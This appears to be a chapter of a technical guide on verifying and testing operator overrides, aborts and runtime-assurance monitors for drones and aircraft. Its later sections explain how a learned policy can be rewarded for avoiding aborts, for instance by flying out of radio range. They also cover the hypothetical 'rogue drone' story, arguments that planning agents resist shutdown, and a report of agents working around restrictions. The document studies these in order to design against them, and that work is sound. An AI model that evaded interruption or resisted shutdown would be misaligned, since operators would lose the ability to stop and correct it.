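Requirements for real aircraft usually begin as English sentences, and translating them into a formal language can expose problems before anyone runs a model checker. *The Ten Lockheed Martin Cyber-Physical Challenges* (Mavridou, Bourbouh and colleagues, 2020) translates the requirements for ten flight-control problems that Lockheed Martin had published with working models, using FRET, an open-source NASA tool in which engineers write requirements in a restricted form of English. The drone's first property would become "Upon abort the drone shall within 2 ticks satisfy abort_mode". FRET converts the sentence into temporal logic and shows its exact meaning in text and diagrams.

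One of the ten problems is an autopilot that commands a safety manoeuvre near obstacles. Two of its requirements apply in the TRANSITION state. The autopilot must change to STANDBY when the pilot is in control, and to NOMINAL when the system is supported and the sensor data is good.

The STANDBY requirement passed, but the NOMINAL requirement failed with a one-step counterexample in which the pilot was in control, the system was supported and the data was good. In that case the two requirements call for different states, and no software can be in both, so they are "unrealizable" together. When Mavridou and colleagues added "and the pilot is not in control" to the NOMINAL requirement, it passed.

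The model already put the pilot first, since it went to STANDBY in the counterexample. But the written requirements did not specify this priority, so a programmer working from them alone could just as well have chosen NOMINAL. Mavridou's *Capturing and Analyzing Requirements with FRET* reproduces a list of requirements with a more worrying clash in the NOMINAL state. Bad sensor data must send the autopilot to MANEUVER, and a pilot in control must send it to STANDBY. If the manoeuvre takes priority, the listed requirement for moving from MANEUVER to STANDBY does not apply while the data is bad, because it needs good sensor data as well as a pilot in control.

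Requirements can also conflict over time. In slides from NASA (2022), one requirement moves the autopilot from MANEUVER to STANDBY and keeps it there for the next five ticks, while another moves it from MANEUVER to TRANSITION within five ticks. When the conditions for both are true, no sequence of modes can satisfy both requirements.

Mavridou also asks whether such a rule applies whenever its conditions hold or only when they become true. In FRET, "upon" normally means the moment a condition becomes true, but it also covers a condition that is already true when the requirement starts to apply. Including that case can be dangerous for a disarm switch, as the Orca crash showed, so the requirement should specify the switch's movement rather than its position.

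Mavridou and colleagues expressed 69 of the 74 requirements in FRET. They ran 64 through the model checker Kind 2, which proved 23, found counterexamples to 23 and could not decide 18. Some counterexamples came from ambiguous wording or an incomplete model rather than faulty software. The undecided requirements included all four for a small neural network and all seven for a program that guides a drone after a moving target. By contrast, the checker decided all 13 requirements for the autopilot's states in under two and a half minutes in total. This method suits mode logic much better than it suits the calculations that steer the aircraft.

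A model can also satisfy a requirement only because the situation the requirement covers never occurs. For example, a rule about resuming a mission after the link drops holds trivially if the model's link can never drop. Mavridou and colleagues therefore checked whether the situation described in a requirement could occur, and in another autopilot they found a mode that the software could never enter.

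*Adventures in FRET and Specification* (2025) describes an aircraft engine controller for which an industrial partner, Collins Aerospace, supplied 14 requirements in ordinary English and 20 test cases. These became 42 formal requirements, so a designer who plans for one formula per sentence will probably run out of time.

### An air taxi whose pilot has the last word

To prove that a person's decision prevails, the designer has to include the person in the model. Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues (2021) did this in *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* for a simulated air taxi with a human pilot and a software copilot. The pilot makes the final decision in both of their scenarios. In the first, tall buildings make GPS unreliable and the copilot recommends another sensor. In the second, the pilot aborts a landing because a damaged vehicle is blocking the pad,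 and the copilot proposes alternative sites.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues first wrote down what the copilot and the pilot would each do, and proved that the pair would then behave correctly as a team. For example, if the pilot disagrees that a sensor is unreliable, the aircraft keeps using it. They then translated the copilot's program for a model checker and tested whether it behaved as they had assumed in the proof, with 24 queries about the sensor scenario and 26 about the aborted landing.

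The work exposed nine errors. Five were in the copilot's design, two in the translation, one in the copilot's requirements and one in the assumptions about the pilot. Two of the design errors affected aborts. The copilot missed the pilot's selection after an aborted landing, and it never reset its abort flag after handling an abort. A flag that stays set could make the software treat the next approach as aborted too.

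One of the translation problems was harder to notice because a wrongly declared variable made properties pass when they should have failed. A designer can guard against this by including a few statements known to be false, such as "the drone never leaves the ground", and confirming that the checker rejects them.

The study proves that the pilot has authority, not that the flight is safe. If the pilot wrongly trusts a faulty sensor, the aircraft keeps using it, as the property requires. The proof also assumes that the pilot answers every sensor warning on time. Bhattacharyya and colleagues left late and missing answers to future work, but the slow takeover at Lydd showed that these cases matter most to a drone operator.

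### Comparing the drone with what its operator expects

Rushby's method checks for mode confusion by running two state machines side by side. One describes the automation and the other describes what the operator thinks it will do. The model checker searches for any sequence of events after which the two no longer match.

His example comes from a NASA simulator study of airline crews. A captain was climbing to 5,000 ft with "altitude capture" armed, which should have levelled the aircraft at that height. Near that height, the autopilot began levelling off and disarmed the capture. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the rate of climb, which cancelled the levelling manoeuvre. With the capture disarmed, nothing limited the climb, and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 ft after the captain intervened. The only warning was a small window on the display that went blank.

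Rushby modelled a pilot who believes that the capture, once armed, stays armed until the aircraft reaches the selected height or the pilot disarms it. The checker reproduced the captain's mistake in 0.24 s on a late-1990s computer. Rushby then tried a repair proposed by Leveson and a colleague, who had studied the same autopilot by hand. The repair kept the capture armed until the aircraft was level, but the checker found a new surprise, because selecting "altitude hold" now disarmed the capture. After Rushby corrected that, the checker found that pressing the capture button a second time during the levelling manoeuvre disarmed the capture, but the aircraft levelled off anyway.

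Rushby's last repair makes the autopilot ignore the button during that manoeuvre, after which the two machines match in all seven reachable states. He made the same change to the pilot's beliefs, so the result holds only for a pilot who knows that the button does nothing then. A pilot who doesn't know this would still be surprised. Rushby chose this repair for simplicity and did not claim that his model matched the real autopilot. On a drone, the same repair would also be a poor choice for any button that the operator might need in an emergency.

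The method can also represent a forgetful operator. Rushby added an event called "whoops", which flips the pilot's belief at random, and a light that shows whether the capture is armed. If the pilot reads the light before each action, the result never surprises them. The light in his model is always up to date, whereas a drone's mode display may be more than a second old if it relies on the heartbeat. A designer who copies this remedy has to include that delay in the model.

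The example drone's "abort outstanding" flag is a simple model of the operator's belief that the mission has stopped. A more detailed model would add the belief that a drone in HOLD stays there. The checker would then report the automatic change to RETURN when energy runs low as a violation of that belief, so the operator's screen needs a countdown to that change.

### Modelling an operator who gets tired

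Rushby's model represents only whether the pilot knows something, but real operators also slow down, lose concentration and differ from one another. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (Wang and Pinto, 2023) notes that engineers cannot directly measure workload, trust or boredom, and that people are considerably harder to model than machines. It adds that safety analyses have traditionally treated the operator only as a defence against hazards, even though people also fail.

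Feng, Wiltsche and colleagues (2015), in *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems Interacting With Human Operators*, address this using the example of a drone that watches a network of roads. The drone does most of the flying between six waypoints. The operator aims the camera, decides how many times to circle each waypoint for a better picture, and chooses the next road at three of them. Some areas are dangerous to fly through. They aim to compute a flight plan that, for example, uses the least fuel with a particular operator.

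In one version, the operator's behaviour is random, with probabilities that depend on skill, workload and fatigue. The model is a Markov decision process, in which the drone chooses an action at each step and the probabilities determine what happens next. In the other version, the drone plays a game against the operator, and its plan has to work whatever the operator does.

Feng and colleagues call their operator model hypothetical because they based it on broad trends in studies of human performance. In one of those studies, people watching for rare signals began to respond less often after as little as three minutes, and their response rate levelled off at 70–80% of its initial value. If the inspection drone's operator responds in time to 95% of obstacle warnings when fresh, and this rate falls to three-quarters of that, the operator misses 29% of warnings instead of 5%. If the onboard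 braking fails independently for one obstacle in 1,000, the chance that both the operator and the braking fail rises from 5 to 29 in 100,000. These inputs are illustrative, but a calculation like this can show whether a shorter shift or a second sensor would help more.

The worst-case version suits the abort logic better. The check of the resume rule allowed any operator command at any step, so it covers both panicking and calm operators and needs no data about people. A probability would add little, because the mission should never restart without the operator's request, even if the operator rarely presses HOLD twice.

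Assuming a worst-case operator is too strict for liveness properties. An operator who always asks for another picture could keep the surveillance drone circling forever, so no plan could guarantee that it finishes. *Playing Against Fair Adversaries in Stochastic Games with Total Rewards* (2021) uses a version of the same drone and assumes that the operator is "fair", which rules out endless circling. The inspection drone doesn't need this assumption if its model includes the battery, which eventually forces a landing whatever the operator does.

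### What a proof leaves out

Wongpiromsarn and colleagues stress that a proof applies to a model, and the aircraft may differ from that model. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Luckcuck, 2021) separates verification, which checks whether a product meets its specification, from validation, which checks whether it is the right product. Model checking is a form of verification. WK006's computer followed its touchdown rules, so a proof of that would have succeeded without preventing the crash.

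To find that kind of error, the designer has to represent the true height and the measured height separately and allow them to differ. The property "the software lowers the nose only when the aircraft is on the ground" then fails when a cloud produces a false reading. If the model has only one variable for height, the sensor can never be wrong. As in the hazard analysis, the designer still has to think of the possible difference first.

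Timing is another weak point, because models are usually written as if a command takes effect at the next step. In the air-taxi study, the copilot repeated its commands because they took longer than that to take effect. Mavridou and colleagues found a smaller timing error in an aircraft autopilot. It should have set its target from the roll angle at the moment a mode engaged, but it used the angle from one step (0.025 s) earlier. The example drone's policy and flight controller may run on separate computers, so its model should allow messages between them to arrive late or out of order.

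A simplified model can also leave out the danger. Feng and colleagues mention a Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone, whose operator commanded it to taxi at 6 knots. Its mission software accelerated it to 155 knots, and it ran off the runway. A model with modes but no speeds would show the aircraft taxiing in the correct mode.

The code may differ from the model too. The air-taxi copilot recommended sensors without checking that they were reliable, although its specification required the check. A model goes out of date whenever a programmer changes the software, as the Orca's manufacturer did when it added a filter. The checking tools also have faults, and Mavridou and colleagues found one in Kind 2 during their study.

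One way to narrow the gap is to derive the model from the software's behaviour. *Synthesizing Behavioural Models of CPS Using Automata Learning and Statistical Machine Learning* (2026) does this with simulations of an autopilot from the Lockheed Martin set, which must reach a chosen altitude within 500 s. A learned model avoids the designer's mistaken beliefs about the code, but it may miss a rare sequence that never occurred in the simulations. For the drone's mode logic, a handwritten model of the intended behaviour and a learned model of the actual behaviour would be most useful together, because any difference between them needs an explanation.

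Engineers can also check the requirements during flight. *From Requirements to Autonomous Flight* (2020) describes a NASA project that produces monitors from FRET requirements for ICAROUS, the agency's software for autonomous drones. A monitor checks the code that is actually flying, but it covers only the current flight and detects a violation after it has happened. It therefore needs a safe response, which runtime assurance provides. On the example drone, a monitor that checks every 50 ms could detect MISSION with an abort outstanding and command HOLD before the drone had flown a metre towards its old target.

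## When the mission policy is learned

A monitor of this kind matters even more when the mission policy is a neural network, because a model checker cannot search a network the way it searches a mode table. The example drone's mode logic has about 2.4 million cases, but the number of possible grey camera images, even at only 100 by 100 pixels, has about 24,000 digits. A network also has no row for "if there is a crane ahead, stop". Its behaviour comes from thousands or millions of numerical weights, and an engineer who reads them learns almost nothing about how the drone will respond to a crane.

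Writing the requirement is also hard, because it would have to define a crane in terms of pixels. Luckcuck describes a narrower check for networks, which tests whether two images that look identical to a person can produce different answers. A network that passes could still be wrong about both images. He recommends using learned components only for tasks that suit them, and designing the rest of the system so that their failures cannot spread.

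The operator's override on an inspection drone therefore has to work whatever the network does, and training must not teach the network to avoid aborts.

### Keeping the override out of the policy's reach

Suppose the example drone's policy is now a network on the companion computer, which sends destinations to the flight controller. Four rules keep the override independent of it:

- The operator's radio connects directly to the flight controller. If commands passed through the companion computer, a crash there could block them.
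- The flight controller accepts destinations from the companion computer and nothing else. It rejects mode changes, new settings and any message that carries a ground station's identification number.
- A mode change takes effect without a reply from the policy. If destinations stop arriving for 0.5 s, the drone enters HOLD.
- The operator sees the raw video as well as any labels the network adds. A network that misses a person will also leave that person unmarked on the screen.

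HOLD, RETURN and LAND remain conventional software on the flight controller, because a learned replacement on the companion computer would make the abort depend on the computer the operator is trying to override.

These rules let the operator stop the policy, but a takeover at cruise speed uses 90 m. Something on board has to act sooner.

### How runtime assurance works

Runtime assurance places a simple, verified monitor between the policy and the control loops. On the example drone it works as follows:

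1. The monitor reads the drone's position and speed 20 times a second and calculates how far the drone would travel if it started to brake now.
2. It compares this distance with the distance to the nearest boundary or obstacle. While there is room to spare, the policy's destination passes through unchanged. When there is none, the switching condition is met.
3. A backup controller replaces the policy. It brakes the drone and holds it in a hover.
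4. The policy regains control only when a return condition is met. Here, the operator has to hand control back.

The monitor needs no information about how the network makes its decisions, so engineers can retrain the network without repeating the proof of the monitor. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* warns, however, that they still need some confidence in the policy itself. A policy that meets the switching condition every minute would keep the drone safe but make it useless for the mission.

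In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace the idea to the Simplex architecture, which Seto and colleagues proposed in 1998. Lui Sha applied it to aircraft in 2001 and summed it up as "using simplicity to control complexity". A simple controller that engineers can verify protects a better-performing one they cannot verify. *Certified Control* (2021) gives the Boeing 777 as an example. The 777's main controller is complex, and a secondary controller based on the older 747's control laws keeps the aircraft within limits that the simpler design can handle.

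The standards organisation ASTM International turned the approach into a standard for drones in 2017 and revised it in *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021). The standard calls the untrusted software a "complex function" and the backup a "recovery function". It adds an input manager, which checks sensor data before the monitor uses it, and a switch that passes on commands from only one source at a time. According to Nagarajan and colleagues, the monitor, switch and backup need the level of assurance that the complex function would have needed on its own. Developers therefore have to prove the safety of these parts, which are small enough to make that feasible, instead of the safety of the complex function.

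They also require a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a backup that can keep the aircraft safe at every point where the policy may operate. If either is missing, the designer must add it or keep the policy out. The example drone's backup is to hover, which needs a position fix, so the policy may not fly under a bridge deck that blocks satellite signals unless the drone has another way to hold its position.

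NASA research on small drones between 2015 and 2017 led to the standard. The research combined several monitors, including ones for ground collision, geofences and forced landings, so it needed rules for when the monitors disagreed. The rules covered when safety outranks the mission and when human life outranks the aircraft. NASA's Safeguard applies the same principle to geofences alone. It is a separate device that tracks the drone's position independently of the autopilot and can end the flight before the drone crosses a boundary. The example drone's outer fence works in much the same way.

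### Where the monitor must act

A drone can still be inside its permitted area when it is too late to stop it from leaving. If the example drone is 10 m from the boundary and flying toward it at 15 m/s, no controller can stop it in time. The monitor therefore has to enforce a smaller region, from which the backup can always keep the drone inside the permitted area.

The switching distance follows the same formula as the takeover distance, vτ + v²/(2a), but the delay τ now arises entirely on board. The 2017 edition of the standard divides this delay into the time to process sensor data, the time to decide and the time for the backup to begin its manoeuvre. If these add up to 0.2 s, the drone flies 3 m before it starts to brake and 37.5 m while braking, so the monitor must act 40.5 m before the boundary. The hazard analysis set automatic braking at 40 m, which allows a delay of only 0.17 s,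 so that distance needs to increase slightly.

| Case | Speed over ground | Delay | Braking | Switching distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise | 15 m/s | 0.2 s | 3 m/s² | 40.5 m |
| Close inspection | 5 m/s | 0.2 s | 3 m/s² | 5.2 m |
| Cruise with a 5 m/s tailwind | 20 m/s | 0.2 s | 3 m/s² | 70.7 m |
| Slower monitor | 15 m/s | 0.5 s | 3 m/s² | 45 m |
| Weaker braking | 15 m/s | 0.2 s | 2 m/s² | 59.3 m |

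The last row shows the danger of overestimating the drone's braking. If the monitor is set for 3 m/s² and the drone achieves only 2 m/s², perhaps because of a heavy camera, the drone crosses the boundary at almost 9 m/s. The monitor should use the weakest braking the designer expects and add an allowance for position error.

The priority table makes the drone hold when it crosses the inner fence, which would leave it hovering about 40 m outside it. With the monitor in place, a drone under the policy's control stops at the fence, and the table's older rule applies only if the monitor has failed.

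Fixed-wing drones cannot stop, so their backup is usually a turn. The turn's radius is v²/(g tan φ), where v is the speed and φ is the bank angle. At 15 m/s and 45° the radius is 23 m, and the aircraft needs additional room to roll into the turn.

A poor condition for returning control to the policy can undo much of this. If the policy regained control as soon as the drone had slowed to a safe speed, it would speed up again, and the drone would approach the fence in a series of jerks, which engineers call chattering. A "latched" monitor avoids this by keeping the backup in control until a separate condition is met. Auto GCAS waits for a clear flight path. The example drone waits for its operator, because the monitor's stop is an abort and the mission must never resume without the operator's instruction. However, a false alarm then leaves the drone hovering, using about 12 Wh a minute, until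 the operator responds. The 2017 edition of the standard treats repeated activations as a possible sign that the complex function is faulty. After three stops in one flight, the example drone flies home instead of returning control to the policy.

### Dangers that a simple monitor cannot detect

A fence is easy to monitor because it is a line on a map. Checking whether anyone is standing on a landing site is much harder. A monitor that did this would need to interpret camera images, probably with a neural network of its own, and the designer would then have two networks to verify. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) notes more generally that when the switching decision involves real uncertainty, the monitor can become at least as hard to assure as the function it guards.

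The paper also requires trusted inputs. If the policy and the monitor both rely on the same image-processing software, that software must be assured to the same level as the monitor. Watchkeeper WK006 showed the risk of bad inputs when its software followed its rules correctly but acted on false laser height readings.

For dangers of this kind, the designer can restrict where the policy controls the drone. The example drone may land under the policy's control only at sites the crew has closed to the public. At other sites, it stops overhead and waits for the operator.

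### Should the operator's commands pass through the monitor?

The ASTM standard allows a person to act as either the complex function or the recovery function. The operator's stick commands should pass through the monitor in the first case, as a pilot's do with Auto GCAS, and bypass it in the second. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a machine-learning autopilot in which the pilot is a second backup, who can disconnect the autopilot or just take the controls.

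Flights of the X-62A support filtering. The US Air Force Test Pilot School uses this modified two-seat F-16 to test new flight software. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* reports five flights in September 2024 in which a monitor called Guardrails filtered a human pilot's commands. The pilot tried to break limits on g-force, altitude and position. In one test, the pilot pulled for far more than the permitted 4g. Because the filtered command took a moment to act, the aircraft still exceeded the limit, but only by a fraction of a g.

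Guardrails passed all 14 test points. This is a good result, but the sample is small. A system that failed one in six such tests would still pass 14 in a row about 8% of the time. In earlier work, a similar filter stopped a quadcopter flying at over 100 km/h before it crossed a virtual wall.

Guardrails blends the two sets of commands rather than switching between them:

u = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command, with λ = e^(−βh)

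Here h is the remaining safety margin and β sets how early the backup begins to act. If h is the example drone's spare stopping distance and β is 0.1 per metre, the backup's share is 14% with 20 m to spare, 61% with 5 m and 100% with none. The transition is smooth, and the pilot keeps some control until the margin is gone. But the same push on the stick has less and less effect as the drone nears the limit, even though the mode has not changed. A plain stop is easier for a drone operator to recognise, while blending is more useful on an aircraft that must work close to its limits for long periods.

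The argument against filtering the operator's commands is that one faulty monitor could block both the policy and the person who should correct it. If the drone's position reading jumps 60 m, the monitor may classify the drone as outside the fence and block every movement, including the operator's attempt to steer clear of a crane.

The priority table already contains a reasonable compromise. Obstacle braking applies to the operator too, unless the operator inhibits it, while the inner fence stops only the policy. The monitor can limit the drone's movement but can never block a change of mode, and the termination command bypasses the monitor.

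### Flights under AI control

Learned policies have flown real aircraft for several years. *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024) describes a DARPA programme in which eight companies entered AI agents in simulated dogfights in 2020. The winning agent then beat an expert human pilot. The programme later put an agent on the X-62A, which flew against simulated opponents. In *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*, Copp (2024) reported that the AI flew Air Force secretary Frank Kendall at more than 550 mph in pursuit of a crewed jet in May 2024.

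The agents have since begun using real sensors. In April 2026 they used data from an infrared pod to fly 27 intercepts of airborne targets in eight flights, according to *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026). *U.S. Air Force Test Pilot School Completes Two Accelerated X-62 VISTA Test* (Bennet, 2026) describes the X-62 as following AI commands within limits set by its users. By July, the Air Force had begun piloted flights and autonomy tests with other F-16s it had modified for AI agents, according to *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s* (Stassis, 2026).

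These flights are strong evidence that learned policies can fly demanding missions, but weaker evidence about monitors, because a monitor acts only when the policy is about to break a limit, and a well-behaved agent may never trigger it. The X-62A also carries a crew. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) lists the precautions for a planned test in which a neural network would fly in formation with another aircraft. The team would plan and simulate every scenario first, keep the aircraft between fixed altitudes, and have a safety pilot ready to take control at any time.

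An uncrewed aircraft has no safety pilot on board. The YFQ-44A flew semi-autonomously in 2025. *Northrop Grumman YFQ-48A Talon Blue First Autonomous Flight* (Comoglio, 2026) reports that another uncrewed jet made its first fully autonomous flight at Mojave, California, on 3 October 2026. "Fully autonomous" means that no person was steering, but the software may not have been learned, so such a flight may provide little evidence about neural networks.

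*Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) tested a learned policy and a monitor together in simulation. A neural network flew a simulated X-62A towards another aircraft, and runtime assurance had to steer it clear. The Guardrails flights tested a monitor on a real aircraft against a pilot who was trying to defeat it. A designer of an uncrewed aircraft needs a test that combines a learned policy, real flight and somebody deliberately provoking the monitor.

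### How training can reward the avoidance of aborts

Many learned policies come from reinforcement learning, in which software tries different actions and gradually favours those that earn a higher score, called the reward. Aborts can distort this process. Suppose the direct route to an inspection site earns 10 points, but the operator aborts 30% of the runs and an aborted run earns nothing. The direct route then averages 7 points, so the software would tend to favour a detour that earns 8 and that the operator never aborts.

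| Route | Score if completed | Aborted runs | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 10 | 30% | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7 |
| Detour | 8 | None | 8 |

The learner ends up taking the detour, as it would whenever the operator aborted more than 20% of the direct runs. It was not programmed to avoid aborts, but avoiding them increases its reward. This may be harmless if the detour is just longer, but it is dangerous if the detour runs behind a hill, where the operator cannot abort the run because the radio signal does not get through.

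Orseau and Armstrong gave a similar example in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016). A warehouse robot gets more reward for carrying boxes in from outside than for sorting them indoors. But it rains half the time, and if the robot is outside then, a person has to shut it down and carry it in, so the robot learns to stay inside. Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if interruptions during training do not change what it finally learns to do, so that it learns neither to avoid them nor to seek them.

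### Leaving interruptions out of the estimate

Their solution depends on how a learner estimates the value of an action. After each step, a typical method updates its estimate like this:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (reward + value of what comes next)

Here α is the learning rate, and the formula leaves out the usual discount on later rewards. Suppose the drone reaches a halfway point on the direct route, where continuing is worth 10 and returning home is worth 0. The current estimate for the route is 10, α is 0.1, and the operator orders a return.

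- A method called Sarsa uses the action the drone actually took next. That was the forced return, so the estimate falls to 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9. Over many runs it settles around 7.
- Q-learning uses the best action available at the halfway point, whether or not the drone took it. That is to continue, so the estimate stays at 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 10 = 10.

With Q-learning, the direct route keeps its value of 10, which is higher than the detour's 8, so the incentive to avoid aborts disappears. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible under certain assumptions and that Sarsa is not. Sarsa can be made safely interruptible with a small change, in which it updates its values using the action the policy would have chosen after an interruption instead of the forced one.

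*Interruptibility* (Yudkowsky, 2017) puts the idea more simply: after an interruption, the agent should update as if it had received the reward it expected. If the direct route earns a reward of 10 when completed and is interrupted 30% of the time, its expected value e satisfies e = 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × e, which gives e = 10.

In this example, deleting the aborted runs from the training data is an easier way to get the same answer. But Orseau and Armstrong warn that deletion can introduce its own bias. Suppose the operator aborts only in gusty weather, when the pictures would have been blurred and worth nothing anyway. The direct route is then worth 7 on average, but its surviving runs average 10, so the learner wrongly prefers it to the detour.

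Safe interruptibility also lowers the drone's average reward to 7 as long as the operator keeps aborting 30% of the direct runs, whereas the detour would have earned 8. The designer accepts this loss so that the operator's interventions do not influence the policy the drone learns.

### Where the assumptions fail

The proof assumes that the reward is correct. In practice, an operator often aborts because of a danger that the reward leaves out, such as people below the route. A learner that disregards the abort keeps choosing that route. The designer should add the danger itself to the reward, for instance as a penalty for flying over people. A penalty for being aborted would restore the original incentive.

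The learner must also keep trying every action in every situation. If the operator always aborts in gusts, the learner gets no data on what happens when the drone continues. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let the agent sometimes ignore the stop button during training, less often as training goes on. Under one of their schedules, with its constant set to 1, an agent that has been in the same situation 10,000 times still ignores about one command in 100. Ignoring commands is acceptable in a simulator but not on a real drone, where every abort must take effect within 0.1 s.

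Other assumptions fit a drone badly. The result for Q-learning assumes a finite set of situations, each reachable from any other, but a crashed drone cannot fly back to its starting point. A neural network also estimates values for situations absent from its training, so a proof about a complete table of values does not automatically apply to it. Designers often train flight policies with policy-search methods, which adjust the policy directly. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether these methods can easily be made safe in this sense.

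The example drone avoids some of these problems because its engineers train its network in a simulator and fix the weights before take-off. The bias can still return if they retrain the network on flight records, so they have to mark in each record where an abort began and which action the policy would have chosen.

The monitor's stops need the same marking, but a small penalty for them is reasonable. Without one, a policy that trains with the monitor switched on may learn to fly at the fence at full speed and rely on the monitor to brake. The policy can reduce this penalty by keeping its distance from the fixed fence line, as the designer wants. Penalizing the operator's aborts would be riskier, because the policy could reduce that penalty by becoming harder to stop.

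### The "rogue drone" of 2023

A well-known story about an AI drone killing its operator is an extreme example of this incentive. In 2023, reports spread that a US Air Force colonel had described this happening in a simulation. *Air Force official’s musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* (Demarest, 2023) reported that the Air Force said no such simulation had taken place. A spokesperson called it "a hypothetical thought experiment, not a simulation".

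The story is therefore not evidence of how any drone has behaved. As a thought experiment, it illustrates the same problem as the two routes. If a score rewards finishing the task but not obeying, anything that prevents a stop command raises the score. But a learner can discover such an action only if its training environment allows it, and a network that chooses inspection routes has no way to attack anyone.

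Software that plans ahead raises a harder problem than biased averages. Arbital's *Utility indifference* argues that an agent that understands it cannot reach its goal once switched off will, by default, resist being switched off. It would do so even if it had never experienced an abort, and correcting the value estimates after each abort would not be enough to prevent it. The argument is theoretical, but related behaviour has appeared outside aviation. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its AI agents had often worked around restrictions instead of stopping.

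An independent override path limits what such a policy could do, whatever it has learned. The example drone's network can send only destinations, so it cannot change the mode, alter a setting or block a message. It could still send the drone somewhere the radio does not work. The lost-link rule would then bring the drone home, unless the operator approved that gap in contact before take-off. The policy must therefore have no part in proposing those gaps.

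## Testing overrides and aborts in simulation and in flight

A proof of the mode logic applies only to a model, so the designer also has to test the drone itself. Testing usually goes through four stages. Each stage uses more of the real system than the last, which makes tests slower and failures more expensive.

| Stage | What is real | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software simulation | The flight code | Wrong mode changes, wrong priorities, faults that depend on the order of events | Slow processors, loose connectors, sensor errors that nobody simulated |
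| Flight computer with simulated sensors | Also the flight controller, radio and ground station | Missed deadlines, link delays, faulty switches | Wind, vibration, real sensor errors |
| Tethered or segregated flight | Also the aircraft and its sensors | Stopping distance, radio coverage, drift during a landing | Rare weather, tired operators, unfamiliar sites |
| Operations | Everything | How often aborts happen and how they end | Dangers that have not come up yet |

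A tether prevents a flyaway, so it suits the first tests of takeovers, landings and motor shutdowns near the ground. But the example drone needs 39 m to stop from cruise speed after a command reaches it, so braking tests need free flight over ground closed to the public. The crew can imitate a low battery by falsifying the reading, and a lost link by switching off a transmitter, as long as the independent termination system still works. Any fault that appears in flight should become a new simulation test.

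### Counting the combinations

| Factor | Values | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Current mode | MISSION, HOLD, MANUAL, RETURN, LAND, TERMINATE | 6 |
| Operator's request | Take over, hand back, hold, return, land | 5 |
| Flight phase | On the ground, take-off, cruise, inspection, final descent | 5 |
| Link | Steady, restored but not yet steady, lost | 3 |
| Battery | Enough to continue, enough only to get home, enough only to land | 3 |

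These give 6 × 5 × 5 × 3 × 3 = 1,350 combinations. The termination command needs separate tests because it has its own hardware and ends the flight. In 450 of the combinations, the link is lost and the request cannot arrive, so the test checks that the request does not take effect when contact returns. A few combinations may be impossible, and the tester should record why.

Running all 1,350 tests in simulation is practical. In *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions*, Chambers, Russell Bernal and colleagues (2026) ran 11,160 simulated drone tests in 248 hours on one computer, or one every 80 seconds. At that rate, the example drone's tests would take 30 hours. In flight, at 15 minutes each, they would take about 42 working days.

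Pairwise testing reduces the number of tests by requiring only that every value of each factor appear at least once with every value of each other factor. The table contains 190 such pairs. Each test covers ten of them, but only one of the 30 that combine a mode with a request, so the set needs at least 30 tests. Thirty tests would take about eight hours in flight.

A pairwise test set can easily miss a fault that occurs only when three particular values are combined. Suppose the drone ignores a hold request only when it is in RETURN and on its final descent. A pairwise set of 30 tests combines RETURN with a hold request once, in one of the five flight phases, so it has about a one in five chance of finding the fault. Covering every combination of three values would take at least 150 tests.

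*PGFuzz* (Kim, Ozmen and colleagues, 2021) reports 156 faults in three open-source autopilots, sorted by the types of input needed to trigger them: settings, user commands and environmental conditions. One type was enough for 132 of the faults, 23 needed two types, and one needed all three. This is only weak support for pairwise testing, because a fault that needs three different settings still counts as needing only one type. The designer should therefore run every combination in simulation and reserve the pairwise set for flight tests.

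### Event order and timing

In each of the 1,350 tests, the operator makes one request in a fixed situation. If the operator makes two requests in a row, there are 25 ordered pairs to test instead of five single requests, which raises the total to 6,750. Testing each pair with only three gaps between requests (short, medium and long) raises it to 20,250, or about 19 days of simulation at 80 s per test.

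Chambers and colleagues tested *Drone Response*, their own software for search-and-rescue drones, which runs on top of PX4. In one set of tests, a simulated pilot tried to take over during take-off by switching to Position mode, after a delay chosen at random within a short, medium or long band. When the switch came within a second of the start of the take-off state, it had no effect in any of the 20 runs. With a delay of 1 to 5 s, 65% of the switches had no effect, and with 5 to 10 s, all of them worked.

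The cause was a mode change that the operator had not requested. The drone began its take-off in PX4's Stabilized mode and then switched to Offboard mode, in which the mission software steers. The team had not known that a takeover worked reliably only after this switch. A tester who always waited six seconds would have missed the problem. When the researchers repeated the test with a real six-rotor drone, it took off and the pilot could not take control.

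### Automated searches for faults

Much of the research on automated testing focuses on software crashes, but a drone can fail to carry out an abort command while its software runs normally. To test for such failures, Kim and colleagues wrote 56 rules for correct drone behaviour, mostly from the autopilots' manuals, and expressed them in timed temporal logic. Their tool changes the inputs to a simulated flight, measures how close the drone comes to breaking a rule, and reuses the inputs that brought it closer. It found 156 faults in 48 hours, and developers acknowledged 106 of them. More than half were missing range checks on settings.

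Another fault involved ArduPilot's parachute. The manual gives four conditions for releasing it, but on a manual release the software checked only the minimum height. When the tool released the parachute during an automatic flip, the drone lost control and hit the ground six seconds later.

Writing the rules took about 13 hours in total. A team that has already written formal properties for its mode logic has done part of this work and can use them to judge its simulated flights.

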